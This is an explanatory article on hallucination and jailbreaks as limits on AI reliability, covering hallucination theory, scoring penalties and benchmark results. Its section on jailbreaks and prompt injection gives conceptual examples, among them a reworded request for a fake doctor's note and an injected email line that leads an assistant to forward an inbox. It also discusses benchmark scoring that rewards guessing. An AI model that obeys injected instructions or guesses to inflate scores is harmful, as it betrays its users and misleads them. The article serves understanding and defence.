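# Hallucination and jailbreaks as limits on relying on AI in high-stakes work

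## What hallucination, jailbreak and reliability mean

Language models are AI systems that produce text, including answers to questions, summaries of documents and computer code. Two of their failures affect whether people can rely on them where mistakes are serious. A model sometimes states a falsehood as fact, which researchers call hallucination. People can also sometimes use a technique called a jailbreak to get a model to give help that its developer meant it to refuse. Engineers have long had terms for how often a system fails and how much each failure matters. Most of these terms apply to hallucination, but far fewer apply to jailbreaks, because people cause jailbreaks deliberately. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, found that hallucinations had generally become less likely since January 2025, but that no combination of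 methods yet gave the high reliability that critical domains require.

### How a language model produces text

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token given the text so far, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The model learns to make these predictions in pre-training, when developers run it over an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet, and adjust the strengths of its internal connections to improve its predictions. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that this text has no labels marking which statements are true. Pre-training yields a base model, which continues a passage fluently but makes a poor assistant. Developers then train it further by showing it examples of good answers, rewarding responses that people prefer and penalising those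 they do not. In this stage the model learns to follow requests and to refuse some, such as a request for help with building a weapon. The public product also has other parts, such as web search and filters that block harmful requests or answers. Refusal training, filters and the monitoring of use make up the system's *safeguards*.

### Hallucination

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as true. For example, OpenAI researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the birthday of one of them, Adam Kalai, and it gave three different dates, all wrong. When they asked for the title of his doctoral dissertation, it confidently gave three different titles, also all wrong.

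An unsupported statement can be a hallucination even if it is true. Suppose a model summarises a patient's notes and adds a symptom that the notes do not mention. Even if the patient has that symptom, the summary is defective, because a doctor will take it as a record of what the notes contain. In its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), the US standards agency NIST uses the term *confabulation*, which covers both such departures from the source material and statements that contradict what the model wrote earlier in the same exchange. NIST notes the complaint that "hallucination" attributes a human characteristic to a machine, which is fair, but "hallucination" is still the usual term.

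Not every error is a hallucination. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists failures of basic reasoning, failures on unfamiliar inputs and failures in using tools as separate problems, though the categories overlap. For example, a wrong sum that the model asserts as correct could count as a reasoning failure or a hallucination. A model that answers "I don't know" has not hallucinated, and researchers call that response *abstention*.

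### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. For example, if a chatbot refuses a student's request for a fake doctor's note, and the student rewords the request until the chatbot writes one, the wording that worked is the jailbreak.

Anthropic, an AI company, distinguishes narrow jailbreaks from universal ones in its 2026 *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, which concerns one of its models. A narrow jailbreak extracts some information in particular circumstances. The student's trick, for example, may work only for doctor's notes. A *universal jailbreak* is one reusable method that works on most harmful requests in a whole domain, such as cyberattacks, which gives its user something close to an unrestricted model for that domain.

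In *prompt injection*, someone hides instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page or a file, that turn it against the wishes of the person using it. For example, an assistant program asked to summarise the morning's email might forward the whole inbox to a stranger because one message contains a line instructing it to. The weakness is structural. In its guide to attacks on AI systems, NIST (2025) explains that a language model receives data and instructions through the same channel, so nothing firmly separates text to be summarised from text to be obeyed.

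Authors differ on whether jailbreaks count as prompt injection. NIST's glossary entry for *prompt injection* covers any attack that exploits the joining of untrusted input to a prompt from a more trusted party, which would include many jailbreaks. The software developer Simon Willison, in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a short note of January 2024, objected when an earlier edition of the NIST guide classified jailbreaking as prompt injection. There is a good practical reason to keep the terms separate. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and the harm usually falls on other people. In the email example, the attacker is a third party and the user is the victim, so a defence that only watches for ill-intentioned users would miss the attack.

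### Reliability, capability and severity

The standard engineering definitions come from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004). A system delivers *correct service* when it does what people intend it to do, and a *failure* is an event in which the service departs from that. A written specification only describes the intended function, so a system can match its specification and still fail if the specification left something out.

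Reliability is the continuity of correct service. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) restates the classical definition of reliability as a number, which is the probability that a system will do its job without failure over a stated length of time and under stated conditions of use. The paper then explains why this definition fits AI agents badly. For a language model, the conditions include the subject and language of the questions, the length of the documents it has to handle, and whether it can search the web. It is much harder to specify conditions for a system that accepts any text than for a pump, whose manufacturer can list the temperatures and voltages at which it must work. A reliability figure without stated conditions means very little.

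Capability, as distinct from reliability, is what a system can do, and developers usually summarise it as an average test score. Suppose two models each answer 90% of a hospital's questions correctly. Model A gets every question about children's doses wrong and every other question right, while Model B fails on an unpredictable tenth that changes from day to day. The hospital can send questions about children's doses to a pharmacist and use Model A for the rest, but somebody has to check every answer from Model B.

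Reliability also leaves out severity, since it counts all failures equally. Avižienis and colleagues call a failure minor when its harm is similar in size to the benefit of correct service, and catastrophic when the harm is orders of magnitude greater. They treat *safety*, the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and surroundings, as a separate attribute. A lift that keeps stopping between floors is unreliable but may be safe. NIST's definition of risk combines an event's probability with the magnitude of its consequences.

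The same taxonomy also distinguishes *signalled* failures, which come with a warning, from unsignalled ones, and this distinction fits language models well. If a model abstains on a question it should have been able to answer, the failure is signalled and the user knows to look elsewhere. A hallucination is unsignalled because it looks like an ordinary answer. Two systems with the same number of failures can differ a great deal in how many of them are signalled, and where the stakes are high, this difference may matter more than the total.

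### Failure per use, failure per hour, and nines

Engineers state failure rates either per use or per hour. A rate per use suits equipment that acts only on demand, such as an airbag, while a rate per hour suits equipment that runs continuously, such as the flight controls of an airliner. Converting one into the other requires knowing how heavily people use the system:

failures per hour = probability of failure per use × uses per hour

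Suppose a model gives one wrong answer in every 1,000. A clinic that asks it ten questions a day will get a wrong answer about every 100 days. A program that queries it 200 times an hour will get one about every five hours, and a public service that handles a million questions a day will give about 1,000 wrong answers a day. The model's reliability per use is the same in all three cases.

For high success rates there is a shorthand, which is to count the nines in the percentage.

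| Name | Success rate | Error rate | Failures per million uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One nine | 90% | 1 in 10 | 100,000 |
| Two nines | 99% | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| Three nines | 99.9% | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Four nines | 99.99% | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| Five nines | 99.999% | 1 in 100,000 | 10 |

Each extra nine means eliminating nine out of every ten failures that remain. Percentages hide this. Going from 90% to 99% looks like a large gain and going from 99.9% to 99.99% looks like a rounding matter, yet both cut the failures tenfold. (Formally, the number of nines is −log₁₀ of the error rate, so 99.5% is about 2.3 nines.)

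Suppliers of computer services also use nines for *availability*, the share of time a system is ready to work, and the two uses are easy to confuse. Avižienis and colleagues mention a planned replacement for the American air traffic control system whose first requirements allowed three seconds of complete outage a year, about seven nines. A new contract in 1994 relaxed the limit to five minutes, about five nines. Those figures measure whether the system is running, so a chatbot could be online 99.999% of the time and still get one answer in ten wrong.

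### Accidental and adversarial failure

Avižienis and colleagues divide the human-made causes of failure into malicious and non-malicious ones, according to whether anyone intended harm. Hallucination occurs even when people ask ordinary questions in good faith, so an evaluator can take a sample of such questions, count the false answers and report a rate, much as a factory samples parts to measure its defect rate.

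A model's hallucination rate also depends on the mix of questions it is asked. For example, a model that hallucinates on 1% of questions about well-known matters and 20% of questions about obscure ones would have an overall rate of 2.9% if one question in ten were obscure, and 10.5% if half were. A published hallucination rate is therefore informative for a given workplace to the extent that the test questions resemble the work done there.

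A jailbreak requires a *vulnerability*, meaning a weakness inside the system that lets something outside it do harm, and a person who looks for that weakness. Counting jailbreaks in a million everyday conversations would show how often people currently try and succeed, but very little about what a determined attacker could do.

If each attempt to get past a safeguard has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of success, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − 0.999^*k*. That is 0.1% for a single attempt, which makes the safeguard seem 99.9% reliable, but 63% for 1,000 attempts and over 99% for 5,000. The real chance over many attempts is probably higher, because attackers learn from refusals and can reuse or share whatever works. Attackers with more skill or money are also more likely to succeed. An attack success rate is therefore meaningful only for a stated attacker and number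 of attempts. NIST also cautions that current evaluations may underestimate what people with "more time, resourcing, or luck" can do.

For this reason, developers who work on safeguards tend to talk about the resources needed to produce a jailbreak. According to Anthropic, testers inside and outside the company spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards of Fable 5 before its release, and none found a universal jailbreak. The company still thought it likely that someone eventually would, and suspected that no developer could currently achieve perfect resistance. It said it aimed to make jailbreaks either narrow or very resource-intensive to produce. Anthropic was describing its own product during a dispute about it, so its praise for the safeguards deserves some caution and is less credible than its admission that they will probably fail.

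The boundary between accident and attack is not always clear. An attacker can use prompt injection to make a model give a false summary, and the ordinary hallucination rate does not predict how often this will happen. A user can also get past a safeguard without meaning to. For either kind of failure, an ordinary rate is a good guide to frequency only if nobody is searching for the failure.

### What makes a setting high-stakes

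A setting is high-stakes when errors do serious harm, are hard to reverse, or are hard to notice in time. Medicine often meets all three conditions, since a wrong dose can do lasting damage before anyone questions it. In law, a false statement in a court filing may cause a client to lose the case. In infrastructure such as power grids, a mistaken command can take effect at once and reach many people.

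Whether people notice a model's errors depends partly on how they use it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says users tend to trust confident-sounding output uncritically, which weakens review even when a person is nominally checking. It also warns that *agents*, models that use tools to carry out a task over many steps, give people fewer chances to step in because they act instead of making suggestions.

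Weapons belong on the list for a different reason, which is that a correct answer could help someone build one. False instructions may well hinder that person, so making the model more accurate does not reduce this risk and may increase it. Protection has to come from the safeguards and, if someone gets past them, from whatever obstacles remain outside the model.

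## Why language models state falsehoods with confidence

Language models rarely misspell a word or leave a bracket open, yet they make up dates and book titles. Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum, Santosh Vempala and Edwin Zhang proposed an explanation in a September 2025 OpenAI paper, and *Nature* published their revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, in April 2026. They argue that pre-training makes a model produce plausible falsehoods even if every sentence it learned from was true. They think later training could remove this tendency, but developers judge models mostly by tests on which guessing raises the score.

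### Why pre-training leads to errors

A model trained on true text does not have to make errors. It could avoid them by always answering "I don't know" or by only reciting sentences from its training text. But either model would do badly at the goal of pre-training, which is to match the probabilities of the whole body of writing from which the training text is a sample. A perfect match would also be free of errors, but learning it would take an impossibly large sample. The remaining case is a model that does the task well after training on a limited sample.

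Kalai and colleagues answer it by comparing writing with an easier task, which is sorting statements into valid ones and errors. Imagine a test in which half the statements come from the same source as the training text, and so are valid, and the other half are random picks from all the plausible errors. A language model can take this test because it gives every statement a probability. Write |E| for the number of plausible errors and |V| for the number of valid statements. The model accepts a statement if it gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and otherwise rejects it. The theorem is that

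error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is the share of the model's output that is false, and the misclassification rate is the share of the test that the model sorts wrongly. The term |V|/|E| is usually tiny because there are far more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, is the gap between the shares of the model's output and of the source text that the model would classify as valid.

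The proof treats the two kinds of sorting mistake separately. An error that the model accepts has a probability above 1/|E| in the model's output but makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, so it adds at least twice as much to the error rate as to the misclassification rate. The other mistake is to reject valid statements. Suppose these rejected statements make up 30% of the source text. If δ is zero, statements the model would reject also make up 30% of its output. Each valid one has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so together the valid ones account for at most |V|/|E| of the output, and the rest of the 30% must be false. Since half the test consists of errors, the rejected valid statements make up only 15% of it, which gives the factor of two again.

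For example, suppose the only question is one person's birthday, and the training text did not include it. The model therefore gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This is below 1/364, so it rejects every date, including the right one, which makes up half the test. The misclassification rate is 50%, so the theorem gives an error rate of at least 100% − 1/364, or 99.7%. The actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

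Pre-training should make δ small. If a model gave too little probability to the statements it accepts, scaling them all up by the same factor would improve its predictions, and training can easily find an improvement that simple. The paper calls a small δ a weak form of calibration. Calibration usually means that answers given at 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. A model that declines to answer much more often than people do in its training text may have a large δ even if its stated confidence is accurate.

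### Facts that appear only once

Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out the ones it has not read. Kalai and colleagues estimate how many it has missed using a method that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a naturalist has recorded 1,000 butterflies, and 200 of them belong to species she has seen exactly once. The method gives the next butterfly about a 20% chance of belonging to a new species. In the same way, if 20% of the birthday statements in the training text give a birthday that appears only once, about 20% of the birthdays that people go on to mention will be missing from the text. A base model should therefore get at least about 20% of questions about birthdays wrong.

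The exact theorem has correction terms. With a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where the singleton rate is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, N is the number of training examples and |E| is now the number of wrong answers to each question. For birthdays, with 100 million examples and δ at zero, the corrections take off about two percentage points, so the guarantee is 18%. With one million examples it is only about 8%. The authors also describe a calibrated learning method whose error rate comes down to roughly the singleton rate, so the bound cannot be much higher in this setting.

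Adding "I don't know" replies to the training text does not solve the problem, and the theorem already allows for them. A calibrated base model produces these replies about as often as they appear in the text. But people wrote them when they lacked an answer themselves, which has little to do with what information the model lacks.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship in controlled simulations. The hallucination rate started near 0% and rose roughly in line with the share of facts that appeared only once. They then deliberately miscalibrated a model by giving extra weight to 312 examples, about 6% of the training text, and this halved hallucination in some cases. Both results match the theory, although simulated data is much tidier than text from the internet.

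The theory also fits the observation that models rarely get a country's capital wrong, since capitals appear repeatedly in the training text. It fits invented references less well. Authors publicise their work, so article titles tend to appear on web pages, in CVs and in other articles' reference lists. The singleton rate should therefore be low, yet invented references have been a prominent kind of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues point out that this does not contradict a lower bound, and suggest that neural networks store titles less reliably than databases do. That may well be true, but then a law firm or hospital cannot use the singleton rate alone to predict how often a model will invent sources.

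Errors also have other causes. In OpenAI's example, the model DeepSeek-V3 was asked to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one, and answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. Models process text in tokens, which can be several letters long, so they do not receive the letters separately. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and counted correctly. Some questions are too hard for any computer to answer in reasonable time, some are unlike anything in the training text, and the training text contains falsehoods that a model can repeat.

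### Tests that reward guessing

After pre-training, developers could in principle teach a model to decline whenever it is unsure. Vempala said in a December 2025 talk that nothing prevents this stage from reducing hallucination to zero. On this account, the obstacle is how tests are scored. Most give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". An answer with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, while declining scores none, so a model gets the best score by always answering.

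Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential tests and found that nine gave no credit for declining to answer. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which an unhelpful reply gets 3 or 4 and a fair answer that contains hallucinations gets 5 or 6. Developers use test scores to advertise finished models and also to choose data and training methods, so tests that reward guessing can make the model more likely to guess.

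Accuracy can be a misleading measure. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, while its GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong. Each declined to answer the rest. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, even though it gave more than three times as many false answers. When researchers told both models to guess, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate.

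The proposed remedy is to subtract points for errors. Suppose a right answer scores 1, declining scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −L. A model whose chance of being right is p expects to score

p − (1 − p) × L

from answering. This is above zero when p is greater than L/(1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t, the examiner sets L/(1 + L) equal to t, which gives L = t/(1 − t). (The 2025 paper lists a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75. That is a slip, and the formula gives 3.)

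| Threshold *t* | Penalty for an error | Expected score at 80% confidence | At 95% | At 99.95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.9995 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.999 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −1.0 | 0.50 | 0.995 |
| 0.999 | 999 | −199 | −49 | 0.50 |

At t = 0.9, the penalty is 0.9/0.1 = 9, so one wrong answer cancels nine right ones. At t = 0.999, it is 0.999/0.001 = 999. A model that is 95% sure of a drug dose should answer under the first rule and decline under the second. The penalty reflects the severity of an error, so a hospital that thinks a wrong dose does 999 times as much harm as a right one does good should want a threshold of 99.9%. If the model's confidence is accurate, fewer than one in 1,000 of the answers it gives will then be wrong. The scoring rule does not solve the separate problem of getting accurate confidence from a model.

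Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea in school exams and in machine learning. Kalai and colleagues add that tests should include the penalty in the question, which they call an *open rubric*, and that the mainstream tests should adopt this, because developers give much less attention to special tests for hallucination. They tried open rubrics on SimpleQA in February 2026 with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tried a simple precaution, in which the model answers twice and declines if it judges the answers inconsistent. Under ordinary scoring, the precaution lowered the accuracy of all four models, for example from 49% to 42% for GPT-5, so a developer who cared about accuracy would have dropped it. With a stated penalty of 1 for wrong answers, the precaution raised all four models' scores, for example from 0.18 to 0.30 for GPT-5.

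The precaution also raised every model's score when the penalty for an error was 1 point and the question did not mention it, so most of the benefit came from the penalty itself. Stating the penalty also had an effect, raising Grok 4's score without the precaution from 0.02 to 0.22. Most worrying for high-stakes work, all four models scored below zero without the precaution when the stated penalty was 3 or 9, so they would have done better by declining every question.

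### What happens inside a model

The theory treats a model as a list of probabilities and does not describe its internal workings. Interpretability researchers study those workings by measuring a model's internal activity and altering parts of it to see how the output changes. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises a 2025 finding by Lindsey and colleagues, who identified a mechanism that makes a model decline to answer by default. When the model encounters a name it has learned to recognise, internal signals for known people and things suppress this mechanism, and the model answers. Sometimes these signals suppress the mechanism when they should not, and the model hallucinates. The researchers could produce both refusals and hallucinations by altering the mechanism.

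This may be part of why models invent titles for Kalai's dissertation. His name appears in many papers, so a model could easily recognise it without having learned the title.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied the same decision in ten openly available models from five families. Just before a model writes its first token, it has a raw score for every possible token. They took the highest score among tokens that begin an answer and subtracted the highest among tokens that begin a reply such as "I don't know". For one unanswerable question given to a small Qwen model, the difference was 3.25, which made the leading answer token about 26 times as probable as the leading "don't know" token. The sign of the difference matched whether the models went on to answer or abstain 97.6% of the time.

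The difference was usually smaller for unanswerable questions, so the models contained information about which questions they could not answer. Even so, they favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable ones, ranging from 11% for the best model to 41% for the worst. The researchers traced the decision whether to answer to a median of about 5% of each model's components. Components in earlier layers push towards answering, and those in later layers push against it, often too weakly. Making the earlier components ten times stronger nearly eliminated mistaken "I don't know" replies, but making the later ones 1,000 times stronger hardly reduced the unsupported answers.

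Nguyen and colleagues conclude that hallucination is a failure of control, not of knowledge. That seems right for the questions they used, which had no definite answer or came with a text that lacked the necessary information. A forgotten birthday is different because the knowledge is missing, though a model could still detect that it is missing. The main study covered models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading commercial ones. Its conclusion fits the incentive account well, since a model rewarded in training for guessing would plausibly be bad at withholding answers. But nobody in this work compared models trained with and without penalties for errors, so the connection remains a guess.

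### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Several papers claim to prove that hallucination is inevitable. The proofs are less worrying than they sound because of what they assume.

In *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024), Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli define hallucination as any disagreement between a model and a "ground truth" function, which gives the correct output for every input. They prove that for every computable model there is a computable ground truth about which the model is wrong on infinitely many inputs. For one fixed model, it is enough to define the correct answer to each question as something other than the model's answer. The full theorem covers every stage of the model's training at once. They also conclude that no model can eliminate its hallucinations by checking its own work.

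In the proof, the mathematician chooses the truth after seeing the model, in order to contradict it, whereas real birthdays do not depend on a model's output. The theorem is a good reason to doubt anyone who promises a model that is always right, but it does not give an error rate for medical questions.

Suzuki and colleagues proved a stronger version in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025). They allow a question to have several acceptable answers, and show that there is a single ground truth for which every possible language model fails on infinitely many inputs. But as the title says, these failures can be made statistically negligible. A model that fails only on questions longer than a million words fails on infinitely many inputs, and its users might never notice. A program that answers "I don't know" to everything is also a computable model,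 so the theorem can hold only if the ground truth treats "I don't know" as unacceptable on infinitely many inputs, which would be a strange standard in most high-stakes work.

A different argument relies on the halting problem, which is to determine for every program whether it will ever stop. No program can do this. The argument's proponents show that a perfect hallucination detector would solve the halting problem, and so cannot exist. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) comments that the halting argument is really about the impossibility of exhaustive fact-checking. The argument rules out a detector that works on every conceivable statement, but a hospital does not need one that general.

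The statistical results are closer to practice. Kalai and Vempala showed in 2024 that calibrated models must hallucinate at roughly the rate at which true statements are missing from the training text. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, conclude that even a model that gives up calibration will almost certainly hallucinate if it keeps producing statements that were not in its training text, a property they call innovation. They assume that all the training text is true, so a model that hallucinates must also be innovating. More training data does not remove the problem as long as the innovation continues.

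This result depends on two assumptions. The first, that true statements are rare among all possible statements, is reasonable. The second is that, given the training text, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. That is about right for strangers' birthdays but clearly wrong for arithmetic, where a model that has learned to add can produce correct sums it has never read. The more a subject allows people to work out new truths from old ones, the less the theorem applies.

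In the OpenAI paper, Kalai and colleagues give a counterexample to the claims that hallucination is inevitable. They describe a system made of a question-and-answer database and a calculator. It can answer questions such as what the chemical symbol for gold is or what 3 plus 8 equals, and it answers "I don't know" to everything else. This system never hallucinates, so hallucination is inevitable only for base models. By their theorem, the system must have a large δ, the measure of miscalibration, but this does not harm its users.

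The counterexample is correct, but the system is hardly the kind of language model people want. The same paper cites work by Kleinberg and Mullainathan and by Kalavasis and colleagues showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid output or fail to cover the full range of valid output. The practical question is therefore how much a system can usefully answer before it starts making errors, and the impossibility theorems do not settle it. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) takes the middle position that fundamental limits and flawed data guarantee a baseline of hallucination, and that tests that reward guessing add to it. This seems about right for a general-purpose chatbot, but the baseline could be very low for a narrow system that can freely decline to answer.

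### Objections to the incentive account

Wei Xing, an assistant professor, argues in Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow* that people want confident answers to any question and would be disappointed by a chatbot that often declined. Xing also argues that a model needs much more computation to assess its own confidence than to guess, and that falling prices will not close this gap. On this view, better tests will not help much because commercial incentives favor confident answers.

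OpenAI had partly anticipated the point about computation, writing in its summary of the paper that judging one's confidence takes much less computation than being accurate, and that a small model that cannot handle Māori can easily decline a question in Māori. However, the precaution in the *Nature* experiment required running the model three times instead of once, to produce two answers and compare them, so Xing has a point about at least some methods. The objection about users is strong for a free chatbot but much weaker for a hospital or a bank, where a wrong answer can cost far more than the extra computation.

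In the *Nature* version, the authors also concede that a test that states its penalty differs from ordinary use, because users rarely say how confident they want a model to be. A model could learn to be careful when a question states a penalty of 9 but still guess when a nurse types a question without one. Tests with unstated penalties could measure whether a model can judge for itself how serious an error would be, though the authors think such tests would be hard to design. Their scheme also sorts replies into right, wrong and declined, which leaves out hedged replies such as "I would guess March".

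Web search supplies many missing facts, but it does not remove the incentive to guess. When a search finds nothing useful, ordinary scoring still rewards a model for making up an answer.

It is also unclear how much the tests contribute to hallucination. Leaderboards still rewarded guessing when OpenAI released GPT-5-mini, which declined to answer 63% of SimpleQA questions, so a developer can evidently accept a lower accuracy score in exchange for fewer falsehoods. The *Nature* experiment shows that penalizing errors would make a precaution against hallucination look better to people choosing between models. A more direct test would be to train two otherwise identical models, one with penalties for errors and one without, and compare how often each hallucinates when the question does not mention a penalty.

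## How hallucination is measured and how common it is

Language models hallucinate at very different rates on different tests, and researchers count the errors in different ways. One test of factual recall is *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. In December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy on it, answering 79% of the questions correctly and about 12% incorrectly. Google's Gemini 4 Argon answered only about 2% incorrectly, but it answered just under half correctly. The questions are difficult by design, so neither model's error rate is the rate people would see in everyday use.

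### Recall without sources

The simplest kind of test uses short factual questions that the model must answer from memory, without web search or documents. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version of the Artificial Analysis test, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and a combined domain of science, engineering and mathematics. The researchers chose these domains partly because they account for 44% of American wages.

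An automated system wrote the questions by taking facts from official documentation and other authoritative publications and turning each into a question with one short answer, such as a name, a date or a number. It then repaired or removed the bad ones. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has many right answers, so the system changed it to ask for the Privy Council case decided in 2020. It dropped a question about when a programming language's documentation was last modified, because knowing that date has little to do with knowing the language. Jackson and colleagues also tested the questions on models from many developers to make sure the final set was hard enough.

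Before each question, the researchers tell the model to answer only if it is confident, and that declining is better than giving a wrong answer. The results therefore show how models behave when asked to be careful, but most users do not ask for this.

Another language model grades the answers. One question is about the energy content of coal coke, which is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. The grader marks "25" as partially correct and "28.0" as incorrect. If the model being tested replies that it is not certain, the grader marks the question as not attempted. Jackson and colleagues chose Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview as the grader because its marks agreed with human marks more closely than the marks of three other models did.

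Both the grader and the answer key can be wrong. Errors in the key matter most when measuring models that rarely make mistakes. Suppose the key is wrong on one question in 100, and two models both answer that question correctly. If one model actually gives 12 wrong answers in 100 and the other gives 1, they will be scored as giving 13 and 2. This barely changes the first model's error rate but doubles the second's.

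### Net score and hallucination rate

AA-Omniscience has three main measures:

accuracy = right answers ÷ all questions

net score = 100 × (right answers − wrong answers) ÷ all questions

hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partially right answers + questions declined)

The net score runs from −100, when every answer is wrong, to 100, when every answer is right. A score of 0 means the model gives as many wrong answers as right ones. The hallucination rate leaves out the questions the model got right and measures how often it gives a wrong answer to the rest.

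Claude Fable 5.2, at its highest reasoning setting, has an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. The 12-point difference means it gives about 12 wrong answers per 100 questions. It fails to give a fully right answer to 21 questions in 100, so its hallucination rate is 12 ÷ 21, or about 57%. (Artificial Analysis rounds its published scores, so the exact rate could be from about 51% to 63%.) About 13% of the answers it gives are false, or 12 out of 91. The hallucination rate is higher because it excludes the questions the model answered fully right.

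Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports that Gemini 4 Carbon has an accuracy of 58% and a hallucination rate of 11% at its high reasoning setting. Carbon fails to answer 42 of every 100 questions correctly, and it gives wrong answers to 11% of those 42, or between 4 and 5 questions. At its medium setting, the hallucination rate is 4%, so it gives fewer than 5 wrong answers per 100 questions whatever its accuracy.

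The same article gives Claude Opus 5.5 a net score of 48 and a hallucination rate of 50%. Together, these imply an accuracy of about 65%. If the model answered 65 of 100 questions correctly, half of the remaining 35 would be wrong answers, and the net score would be 65 − 17.5, or 47.5.

| Model | Right per 100 | Wrong per 100 | Declined or partly right | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
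| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79 | 12 | 9 | 67 | 57% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 65 | 17 | 17 | 48 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58 | 4–5 | 37 | 54 | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48 | 2 | 50 | 46 | 4% |

Fable is the most accurate of these four models, followed by Opus, Carbon and Argon. Their hallucination rates follow the same order, with Fable's the highest. Fable also has the best net score, but Carbon ranks above Opus on that measure. The hallucination rate can mislead on its own. Of the two Claude models, Opus has a lower rate than Fable but gives more wrong answers, because it misses more questions and so has more chances to make something up.

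A model can have a low hallucination rate but very little knowledge. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards, has the third-lowest rate on the December list, 8%. In the 2025 results, Claude 4.5 Haiku had one of the better rates, 26%, but an accuracy of only 16%, so it gave more wrong answers (about 22 per 100 questions) than right ones.

Which measure to use depends mainly on what happens after the model declines to answer. If a search tool or a colleague can easily take over, the number of wrong answers per 100 questions matters most, and Argon is the best of the four. Jackson and colleagues similarly think that models that know little but seldom guess may suit systems that pass hard questions to outside tools. If nobody can take over, each refusal leaves the user without an answer, so accuracy deserves more weight. Someone deciding how far to trust an answer the model has already given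 needs the share of given answers that are false, which is about 13% for Fable, 21% for Opus, 7% for Carbon and 4% for Argon.

The net score is a reasonable compromise, but its penalty for a wrong answer is only 1. With a penalty of 9, Fable would score 79 − 9 × 12, or −29, while Argon would score about 30. Carbon overtakes Fable once the penalty for a wrong answer is about three times the credit for a right one, and Argon overtakes Carbon at about four times. Few hospitals would set the penalty for a wrong dose that low. These comparisons are only rough guides because the models' instructions did not include those penalties, and the models might have declined to answer more often if the instructions had.

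Jackson and colleagues acknowledge another weakness in the net score. A model that declined every question would score 0, which would have ranked it fourth out of 36 in November 2025. In their tests, the model that declined most often still attempted 42% of the questions.

An overall score can also hide differences between subjects. In the 2025 results, the top models in the six domains came from three different developers, so a law firm should look at the results for law before the total.

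### Why the test changed in October 2026

By autumn 2026, part of the test had become too easy to distinguish the strongest models. According to its description of its methods, Artificial Analysis removed those questions for version 1.1, along with the 600 it had published. It also added new questions and corrected others that were ambiguous or had errors. The new version has 3,000 questions, and the company warns that its scores are not directly comparable with the old ones.

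Removing easy questions lowers accuracy and the net score but need not affect the hallucination rate. Suppose a model gets 63 questions out of 100 right and 19 wrong, and declines 18. Its net score is 44 and its hallucination rate is 19 ÷ 37, or 51%. If 20 of the questions it got right are removed, it has 43 right out of 80, so its accuracy falls from 63% to 54% and its net score from 44 to 30. Its hallucination rate stays at 51% because it still has 19 wrong answers among the 37 questions it didn't get right.

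GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate stayed almost the same, at 51% on the old version of the test and 50% on the new one. Argon's fell from 15% to 4%, and its net score rose from 42 to 46. The corrected questions may partly explain Argon's change, because a model that seldom guesses will have an unusually large share of its recorded errors on questions where the answer key is wrong. Artificial Analysis also changed the grader to GPT-5.6 Luna, which could account for some of the difference. Changing the test cut Argon's measured rate by almost three quarters, so small differences between models on a single version deserve little weight.

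Publishing a test's questions lets outsiders inspect them, but it also lets developers train on them, deliberately or not. Artificial Analysis keeps most of the new questions private and compares results on the public and private ones. Across 86 models at the launch of version 1.1, the average difference in net score was 0.2 points. Developers had had little time to train on the new public questions by then, so this mainly shows that those questions are a fair sample. A much higher score on the public questions than on the private ones would suggest that a later model had been trained on them.

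### SimpleQA Verified and the effect of instructions

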